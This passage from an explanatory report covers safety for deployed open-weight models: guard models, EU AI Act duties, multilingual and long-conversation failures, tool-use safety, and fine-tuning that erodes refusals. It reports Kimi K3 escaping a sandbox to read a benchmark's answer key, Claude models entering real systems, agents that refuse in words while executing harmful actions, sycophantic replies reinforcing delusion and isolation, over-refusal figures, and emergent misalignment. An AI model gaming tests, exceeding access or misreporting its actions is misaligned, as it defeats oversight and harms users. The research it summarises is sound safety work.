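Guards that read the policy did better, but mostly on tests built by their own makers. The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard was right 89.3% of the time on its makers' test and 71.8% on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B, whose makers built DynaBench, scored 80.1% there and 64.1% on AdaGuard's test. A guard's published score is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on someone else's policy.

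Careful setup can matter more than the choice of model. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding agents from leaking confidential data. It reports 96.8% accuracy and 3.0% false alarms with a full written policy, but the same model was only 64.6% accurate with a one-line policy. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a general model with no tuning wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless texts, while a version calibrated for the task flagged one. The sample is small, so the calibrated version's true false-alarm rate could still be above 2%.

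### Accounts, logs, tools and updates

A deployer can often check its users more easily than a provider can. A hospital that runs a model for its own staff already knows who they are and what their jobs involve, whereas Anthropic would need a vetting programme to find out. A deployer that runs a public website doesn't know its users in this way and has to deal with disposable accounts, as a large provider does.

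A deployer can log every request and answer, subject to privacy law, without sending them to another company. But it will see only its own traffic, so someone who spreads a suspicious project over ten small services may look harmless to each of them.

When a model can take actions, tool permissions matter, and the deployer fully controls them. The bank's assistant can draft messages without being able to send them. The deployer can also run the model in an isolated environment with no access to the internet or passwords. These limits hold even if the model doesn't behave as it was trained to, as long as they are configured correctly.

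Simple permissions don't work for some actions. Sending a document may be routine in one application and forbidden in another, so a guard has to check the action against the policy. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 93.7% accuracy on about 7,000 records and a full review time of about 240 milliseconds, but accuracy varied widely between tasks. In a test on software vulnerabilities, the guard was correct on 96.9% of single functions but only 50% of function pairs. PolicyGuard took a median of 669 milliseconds, and over 2.3 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases. An agent that takes fifty steps would spend more than half a minute waiting for PolicyGuard.

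The deployer is also responsible for updating the guard and fixing the model. It can rewrite a guard's policy in minutes, and its model won't change without notice, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI updated it. Some of this work can be automated. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter in which a judge model checks answers before users see them. After each failure, the software writes a new rule in about two seconds and applies it first to later requests of the same kind. Checking the rules adds 11 to 15 milliseconds, compared with about a second for the judge. A system that adds rules only after harmful answers could gradually block more harmless requests, so someone still has to review its rules.

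Rebuilding these protections takes staff time, which many companies don't put in. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that many organisations adopt open-weight models for cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks.

### When a cloud company runs the model

Many deployers use an open-weight model without owning the machines. How much the cloud company can do for safety depends on what it sells.

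If a hosting company rents out bare machines, the customer installs the model and is responsible for nearly every safeguard, because the host sees little of what passes through the model. If the host runs the model itself and sells access through an API, it can screen requests, limit their number and suspend accounts, much as OpenAI or Anthropic does. But it may leave filtering off or charge extra for it. The customer has to check the contract and run its own tests, and should repeat those tests after changing hosts, because the same weights can come with different filters.

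Customers must do some of the safety work themselves, whether the model is hosted or self-hosted, because only they know what their application is for. A host can't tell, for example, whether a pharmacy's assistant should discuss fatal doses. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow the system message over the developer's message, and the developer's over the user's, when they conflict, so that a host and its customer can each set guardrails.

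A deployer can also use a hosted filter while keeping the main model in-house. Mistral offers a free hosted moderation model that can read long conversations, and Mistral (2026) lists jailbreak detection among its features. Using it sends the texts outside the deployer's machines, which may defeat the purpose of self-hosting. Shieldstral avoids this problem because Mistral supplies it only as a download.

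### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the provider has further duties, including testing the model for safety and reporting incidents.

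Fine-tuning someone else's model rarely makes a company its provider. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) set an indicative threshold:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

Safety fine-tuning normally falls far below this threshold. For a given model, computing grows roughly in line with the amount of training text, and fine-tuning uses very little text compared with pretraining. A complete modern post-training recipe comes closer. Olmo 3 Think's post-training took about 19% as much processor time as everything before it, and the later extension of reinforcement learning would bring that to about 29%. Processor time is only a rough stand-in for the number of operations, but long reinforcement learning runs could bring some modifiers near the threshold. The Commission expects the number of such modifiers to grow.

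If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The lower figure can be strict, since it is a fiftieth of the ordinary threshold for a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

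The amount of computing used to modify a model is an awkward measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little. The European Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Stripping the safeguards from a powerful model might do that with a tiny fraction of the computing needed to reach the one-third threshold. Yet the Commission's *General FAQ* treats that threshold as the deciding condition. It also notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

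The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this approach in place. None of the eight changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) concerns the threshold, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

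Deployers can fall under EU rules unexpectedly in two situations. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, a company that builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. Keeping a model in-house does not always avoid the rules either, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU.

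### Duties for the finished product

A deployer below the threshold is still responsible for the product it builds. A company that turns an open model into a chatbot and offers it under its own name is usually the provider of an AI system, and such providers have separate duties. The amendments delayed most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until December 2027 or later.

They also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems designed for this and systems whose lack of reasonable safeguards makes such output foreseeable and reproducible. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of suitable safeguards, including refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Rebuilding the provider's protections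 against this kind of harm has therefore become close to a legal requirement. The regulation takes into account how a system reaches its users. It suggests misuse reporting for providers that keep control through a platform, and calls for corrections after an open release to be reasonable in the circumstances.

### Open-source exemptions and licences

The Act's open-source exemption frees a model's provider from writing technical documentation for the authorities, supplying information to companies that build on the model and, if the provider is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A deployer can examine an exempt model's weights, but has no right to the documentation that a closed model's provider must give its customers.

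To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, charge nothing for the model, and let anyone use it, change it and pass it on. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, but it can include proportionate safety restrictions. A deployer that crosses the one-third threshold and sells access to a private modified model can't claim the exemption.

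Both guards carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark changed files. The licence also disclaims any warranty, so a deployer will normally have no claim against OpenAI or Mistral if the guard misses something. OpenAI adds a usage policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. It can sue someone who breaks the policy but can't switch off their copy.

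With a hosted model, by contrast, the provider carries the duties for the model and can enforce its terms by closing a customer's account. Even fine-tuning through the provider's interface may not make the customer a modifier, since the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor. But a customer that sells its own product built on the hosted model is still responsible for that product, including any safeguards its particular users need that the provider doesn't supply.

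## What harm can a partly tamed model do in ordinary use?

A partly tamed model can harm people who never tried to misuse it, even if the deployer filters requests, keeps logs and restricts tools. Most safety training examples are short English questions with an obviously harmful aim, but real users also write in other languages, hold long conversations, ask for advice that nobody had classed as dangerous, and delegate whole tasks. How the model behaves in these cases depends on how well its safety training generalizes to them.

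### Other languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench into 60 languages. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct complied with none of the English originals but with 13.7% of the translations. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model from 2025 complied with 8.5% of the originals and 13.0% of the translations.

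Other models behaved differently. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b complied at most 0.5% of the time in both, but gpt-oss-20b also refused 31.8% of harmless requests built from the same sentences. An English test therefore can't even show whether a model will do better or worse in other languages.

Harmful requests are hard to produce in 60 languages because a well-behaved model refuses to translate them. The researchers therefore used templates. Software first removes the words that make a request harmful, so that a question about making a nerve agent becomes "How do I make [substance] at home?", which a model will translate. The software then fills the gap in the new language, once with something harmful and once with something harmless, such as soap. Some versions use local groups, events or institutions. Because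 these details change along with the language, the comparison with the English originals doesn't isolate the effect of language.

The local versions were no harder on average than the generic ones, but with the wording held fixed, the two had fewer than half of their failures in common. A team that only translates its English test will miss some of the failures that local versions expose.

Neuwinger and colleagues also used templates for training. They started from 2,000 other English requests, expanded them into 44 languages, and fine-tuned models on refusals, answers to the harmless twins and general instructions. They then applied DPO, the preference training described earlier, to pairs of each model's own answers. The table shows the results for four models that their makers had already tuned. Each cell gives the percentages before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO.

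| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | School maths score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

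Both Apertus models ended up safer and less prone to refuse harmless requests. Olmo also became much safer, but it went from refusing one harmless request in 37 to about one in five. Llama's over-refusal almost returned to its original level on this test, but on OR-Bench, a separate public test, it rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the researchers' judge model classified about a fifth of those prompts as harmful enough to refuse.

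The over-refusal figures in the table are probably too high. When safety experts who spoke the languages checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The loss in mathematics is harder to dismiss, though the researchers suspect that the general instructions in their training mix partly caused it.

The training also helped almost as much in languages it left out as in those it included. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) suggests a reason. In less widely used languages, models often answered harmful requests even though their internal activity still distinguished those requests from harmless ones. If a model already makes that distinction, training only has to link it to a refusal. That may not be enough when the model can barely use the language, as in the earlier Hausa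 test.

### Long conversations

Most safety tests grade a model's reply to a single message. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, followed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B through conversations of up to 15 turns. Other AI models, each given a short backstory, played users who were not trying to defeat the safeguards.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model's internal activity still resembled that of the ordinary assistant. They recorded the activity while each model answered normally, and again while it played up to 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard or a reviewer. From these recordings they computed a direction v, and then a model's position along it:

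v = average activity as the ordinary assistant − average activity in character

position = h · v

Here h is the model's activity during a reply. A high position means that the model is close to its usual assistant behaviour.

All three models stayed near the assistant end when the conversation was about code or editing. They drifted far from it when users talked through emotional problems, as they might with a therapist, or pressed the model about its own consciousness.

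Drift from the assistant persona made harmful answers more likely, but not certain. Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 different openings, each followed by harmful questions, and found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between how far a model had drifted and the rate of harmful answers. A model playing an angel drifted about as far as one playing a demon, but gave fewer harmful answers.

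The individual conversations are more disturbing than the averages. One user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, it promised to be an isolated user's constant companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama told a user who wanted to leave the world behind that doing so would end their pain. People or AI models played all of these users, so the cases show that such replies can happen but not how often.

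The content of the latest message mattered more than the number of turns. It explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Long conversations are risky partly because people disclose more as they go on. Limiting their length would provide only partial protection, since someone in distress can start with the message that triggers the problem.

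Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping. If the position falls below a floor τ, the software changes the activity during the reply:

new h = h + (τ − h · v) × v

If v has length 1, the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the software adds 2v and the position returns to 5. Replaying the worrying conversations with this correction produced gentler replies that pointed users towards other people. In a separate test that asked the models to play harmful characters, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four ability tests. Capping requires access to the model's internal activity, which a deployer with the weights has but an ordinary customer of a hosted model doesn't.

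Conversations with a hostile user deteriorate much faster. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pushing after each refusal, and the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% by the eleventh step. That figure measures resistance to pressure, so it is a poor estimate of what happens to a lonely person who keeps talking.

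### Harm with nothing to refuse

In refusal tests, any answer to a harmless question counts as a success. If a tenant asks how many days she has to contest an eviction, an invented deadline improves the model's over-refusal rate as much as the correct one would.

False statements are common enough to matter. Moonshot's own stress test put the share of false claims at 23.4% for Kimi K3 and 8.3% for its successor, K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. If an answer contained ten claims and the errors were independent,

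chance of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − 0.083)¹⁰ ≈ 58%

For K3 the chance would be about 93%. A stress test presumably targets a model's weak points, so everyday answers should contain fewer errors. Even so, at the newer model's rate, a page of medical or legal advice could easily contain a confident mistake.

Safety fine-tuning can make medical advice worse. In the multilingual study, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a school mathematics test fell by more than 15 points after the fine-tuning. The test didn't include medical questions, but working out a child's dose from body weight is the same kind of problem.

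Biased decisions are harder to spot because each one may look reasonable. A model that ranks job applicants could consistently place people with foreign names a little lower, and nobody reading a single ranking would notice. The usual check is to submit the same application under different names and compare the results. There is no obvious reason to expect refusal training to fix this bias, because none of the requests is one the model should decline.

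### When the model can act

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a search function, a database or an email account. The model uses a tool by writing a short structured command, which software carries out. As an earlier section explained, safety fine-tuning mainly changes the first few words of a reply. It can make the model more likely to start a chat message with "I can't" without making it less likely to write a harmful command, which is a different kind of output.

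Harmful requests can also be harder to recognise in long tasks. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to find out why an employee keeps calling in sick. In a chat, the model might explain that medical details are private, but as an agent it might open the staff file, search the shared mailbox for the employee's name and summarise what it finds. Each step is routine office work, and no single command looks like a request to pry into someone's health.

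Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to a tool. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as ordinary chat and then with tools available. The healthcare tools could retrieve a patient's record or draft a medication plan. Fixed rules decided whether a command was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected health data or left out a required approval. Their main measure is

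share of refusals that failed to carry over = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe command ÷ requests refused in chat

| Model | Refused in chat | Refusals that failed to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the requests in chat, but issued an unsafe command for about 150 of those when it had tools. Command R looks safest mostly because it rarely used its tools. It issued commands for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those commands were unsafe. It used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

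The tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so they differed from the chat versions in wording as well as setting. The requests were also harmful by design, so the figures don't measure how often an honest employee's request would go wrong. Still, they show that a model's good chat score is weak evidence that it will be safe as an agent. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but left Qwen's at 39%.

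A model can refuse and act in the same turn. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven smaller open-weight models a tool that fetches web pages. The models also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the times they used the tool for a harmful request. Fetching a page does little damage in itself, but if the tool sent money or deleted files, a supervisor who read only the replies would see a refusal after the harm was done.

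More refusal training sometimes helps. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which involved tool use. Three models then used the tool for harmful requests 20 to 62 percentage points less often and still used it for nearly all harmless ones. Of the other four, two stopped using the tool for harmless requests, one began repeating fragments of commands, and one fetched harmless pages noticeably less often. The researchers trained each model only once, so another run might turn out differently.

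Hosted models have the same weakness. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that, under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden action in 79.3% of the cases in which it had refused in words.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key

In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had cheated on a cybersecurity test. Frontier ran the test on its own initiative (Insurance Journal, 2026), using free software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The software runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems.

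This sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed connections to a few sites for installing software, including GitHub, where programmers share code. According to *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), K3 checked its network connection, found that it could reach GitHub, copied the test's files and read the solution. Frontier calls this specification gaming, which means reaching the stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend.

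What the episode shows about K3 is debatable. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the model lacked guardrails and that this made it "a very good hacking model" (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). But K3 attacked nobody, and coding agents normally look things up on GitHub. The AI Security Institute rejected Frontier's account of the sandbox and said that users have to configure the software themselves. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings (衡宇, *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, 2026).

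Whoever was at fault, refusal training would have helped little, because nobody had asked K3 for anything harmful. The same thing could happen in a company that asks an agent to make a failing software check pass, if the agent can edit the check. Frontier's advice applies there too: blocking network access by default, allowing only the connections the task needs, and reading the record of what the agent did as well as its result.

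Hosting alone does not prevent such conduct. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The tests ran without the cybersecurity filters used on Anthropic's public products. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that the systems were real.

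### A clinic with two languages

A hypothetical clinic in Lagos wants an assistant for patients who write in English or Yoruba. Its small technical team downloads an 8-billion-parameter base model and fine-tunes it on general instructions, 1,000 English refusals and 1,000 harmless English questions that sound alarming. The team then tests it with 200 harmful requests in English. It complies with two (1%), and the clinic puts it into service.

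In Yoruba, though, the assistant complies with 14% of such requests. If 40% of the harmful requests arrive in Yoruba, the overall rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 14% = 6.2%

or six times what the team measured. One night a patient asks in Yoruba what quantity of his sleeping pills would be fatal. In English the assistant would have responded with concern and an emergency number. In Yoruba it answers the question. A Yoruba speaker with a translated copy of the 200 requests would have found the gap in a few days, and examples in both languages would probably have narrowed it. A guard model might have stopped the answer, but only if the clinic had checked that the guard worked in Yoruba as well.

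In the next failure, which happens in English, a mother asks how much fever syrup to give a 12-kilogram child and adds that the doctor said 15 milligrams per kilogram. The right answer is 180 milligrams, but the assistant says 280. A filter for dangerous content lets the exchange through because the question is harmless and the reply is polite. The team had tested only whether the assistant answered such questions. A pharmacist grading a few hundred answers would have noticed that its arithmetic was unreliable, and the clinic could then have left dose calculations to an ordinary program with the pharmacy's limits built in.

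The assistant also sorts messages by urgency. Patients who write in Yoruba wait longer for a call back because the model misses more of the warning signs in their messages. Nobody complains, since patients can't see each other's places in the queue. The clinic could have discovered this before launch by writing the same 100 messages in both languages and comparing how urgent the model ranked them.

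A retired teacher begins writing to the assistant every evening after her husband dies. During the first week, it suggests a support group. A month later, it agrees that her sister doesn't understand her and that she is better off talking to it. She has never asked for anything the model was trained to refuse, and each reply sounds kind. Staff might have discovered the pattern by playing grieving or confused patients in practice conversations. A nurse with the authority to step in might also have noticed it by reading a sample of the longest conversations each week, with the patients' consent.

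Finally, the clinic connects the assistant to its records and email. A receptionist asks it to send an insurer everything on file about a patient who has made a claim. The assistant replies that it can't share private medical information without consent, and the receptionist goes to look for the form. But the assistant has already emailed the insurer the whole file, including an old HIV test. The team had tested only the assistant's written replies, so it missed this failure in tool use. An email tool that required a valid consent number for any message containing records would have blocked the email, whatever the model did.

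## How does later fine-tuning weaken the safety training?

Suppose the clinic in Lagos repairs all of these failures. A few months later, its team wants the assistant to sound more like the front desk, so it fine-tunes the model again on several thousand real conversations about appointments, opening hours and insurance forms. Although nothing in the data is harmful, the assistant may become more willing to answer requests it used to refuse, and the team won't notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

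### Harmless data, less safe models

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both of which their makers had already made safe. They could change GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

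Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, made the models more harmful, though to a lesser extent. They suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful might work against its tendency to refuse.

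In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied why fine-tuning weakens safety in two newer small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned both on versions of the Alpaca and Dolly datasets that contained no safety-related questions. Compliance with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test, still rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset.

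The researchers then kept the questions but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage. With Dolly's questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass through the data but ended a little less safe than it began. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from new content or a new style in the answers, and much less from updating the weights. A team might lose less safety by letting the model draft the training answers and correcting only what is wrong.

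### Why harmless examples can train away refusals

The effect of a training example also depends on how the model responded before training. If a model already answers a harmless question, another example of answering it changes little, but if the model wrongly refuses the question, the same example trains it not to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

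In one experiment, three tuned models were fine-tuned further on harmless requests that each model was unusually likely to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, flagged none of the examples as harmful. The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 520 dangerous requests became, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
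|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests the model tended to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on four sets of 100 examples. The answers were the same in every set, but before training the model refused 6% of the requests in one set and 18%, 49% and 88% in the others. After training, the harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The scores rose with the initial refusal rate, although the researchers trained on each set only once.

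Fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals broadly only when the model couldn't learn a narrow exception. Before fine-tuning, the model refused over 90% of the requests in each of two of the training sets. One set had a simple surface cue that let the model learn when to ignore its usual caution. After training on that set, the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests, compared with 69% after training on the set without such a cue.

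Few teams would assemble data like this by accident, and most of the harm appeared only when such examples made up more than 70% of the training set. The ordinary examples in the table did almost no damage, a much milder result than Fraser and colleagues reported. But a team trying to reduce over-refusal does train its model to answer harmless requests it had been refusing. It makes sense to include harmful requests with refusals in the same mix, so that the model learns which requests to refuse instead of simply refusing less.

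### Tracing the loss to particular examples

If some harmless examples do more damage than others, a team could try to find and remove them. Reading them is unlikely to help, because their content looks innocent. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared the effects of the examples on the model's weights instead:

score of an example = similarity between its gradient and the gradients of known unsafe answers

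A high score means that learning the example would push the weights in much the same direction as learning to give unsafe answers.

Reddy and colleagues build on a 2024 experiment by He, Xia and Henderson, who used gradients to pick 100 harmless examples from a larger set. Fine-tuning on those examples raised compliance with harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 examples chosen at random. Lists, bullet points and mathematics questions were unusually common among the examples picked using gradients.

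Computing full gradients for a large dataset would take too much time and storage, so Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the results. This let them score all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data in about an hour on eight H100 processors.

The highest-scoring examples often contained failed attempts to run code, arithmetic word problems, or simple programming tasks. One possible reason is that examples with very direct answers teach a general habit of complying at once. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive, since they didn't test whether removing any one type of example makes a model safer.

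### How far a safety score can move by chance

All of these results depend on safety scores that can change for trivial reasons. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. If a team had tried a new safety method in the luckier run, it might have credited the method with a nine-point improvement that came from the seed.

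*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the test. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on school mathematics, it was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of harmful requests from BeaverTails. As training continued in these experiments, harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, whereas Fraser and colleagues had seen it stay high or keep rising.

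The judge model can also be wrong. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, some of the models answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the judge, labelled many of these useless replies unsafe. The harmfulness rate it measured for one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27% to 49% after training, but much of this increase may reflect broken output.

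A difference of a few points between two single training runs is weak evidence that one model is safer. Large effects that appear across several models, seeds and tests are stronger evidence. A team testing its own model should use the same test, judge and settings before and after fine-tuning, repeat the training if possible, and read some of the replies.

### Emergent misalignment

The models described so far became more willing to carry out harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind also behaves badly in unrelated conversations, even when nobody asks for anything harmful.

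Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code, although the user had not asked for insecure code. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including malicious advice and claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. They first reported this effect in 2025 and published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026.

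Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't cause it. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples gives people dangerous code when they expect working code.

The original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers have since reproduced it with other models and data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that four models gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35% of the time after training on three datasets from different domains. Training on well-behaved examples rarely caused misaligned answers.

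One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. A base model learns from pretraining text to imitate many kinds of people, and the bad examples may make it more likely to imitate an untrustworthy one. The persona study looked for this change using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that researchers can often interpret. Features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those linked to refusal, empathy, crisis response and being an assistant became less active. Other work that Reddy and colleagues cite found "misaligned persona" features that researchers could use to control the bad behaviour.

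Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that a model fine-tuned on insecure code also behaves badly elsewhere because general bad behaviour is easier to learn than writing insecure code alone. In their experiments, different kinds of bad training data led to a similar internal representation of misalignment. Behaving badly in general had a lower loss on the training examples and was more stable than behaving badly in only one area.

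*Re-Emergent Misalignment* says that later fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. That fits the weaker refusal features, but erosion alone wouldn't obviously strengthen sarcasm or manipulation. A model could both lose part of its assistant behaviour and take on a worse character, so the two explanations are compatible.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients link the insecure code to the later misaligned answers. They compared a random insecure example with a random secure one to see which had a gradient closer to those of the misaligned answers. The insecure example was closer 86.5% of the time in a misaligned Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in Qwen, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the link was weak in Qwen, this method can't yet reliably warn a team that its data will cause emergent misalignment.

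### Keeping safety in the training

The simplest fix is to mix safety examples into the new data. Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred can be enough. But when Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on such a mix, the models became worse at mathematics, so the clinic would have to check that its assistant could still do its job.

A team can also protect the words that carry much of a refusal. Since safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed limiting how much fine-tuning can change them. In its simplest form, this kind of training minimises

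loss = loss on the new task + λ × change in the probabilities of the protected tokens

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the protection. If it's too low, refusals can still fade, and if it's too high, the model may struggle to learn the new task. A team could also protect the 50 "safety tokens" that Wang, Shi and colleagues identified. But their model kept most of its safe behaviour even without those tokens, so protecting them alone would probably leave some of that behaviour exposed.

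SafeLoRA corrects the model's weights after fine-tuning. It subtracts an untuned model's weights from those of its safety-tuned version to estimate which changes made the model safe, then compares each fine-tuning update with that estimate. If they differ too much, it keeps only the part of the update that matches the estimate. This requires no extra training data, but the developer must have published both versions of the model.

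Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the rate of harmful answers.

| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
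| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
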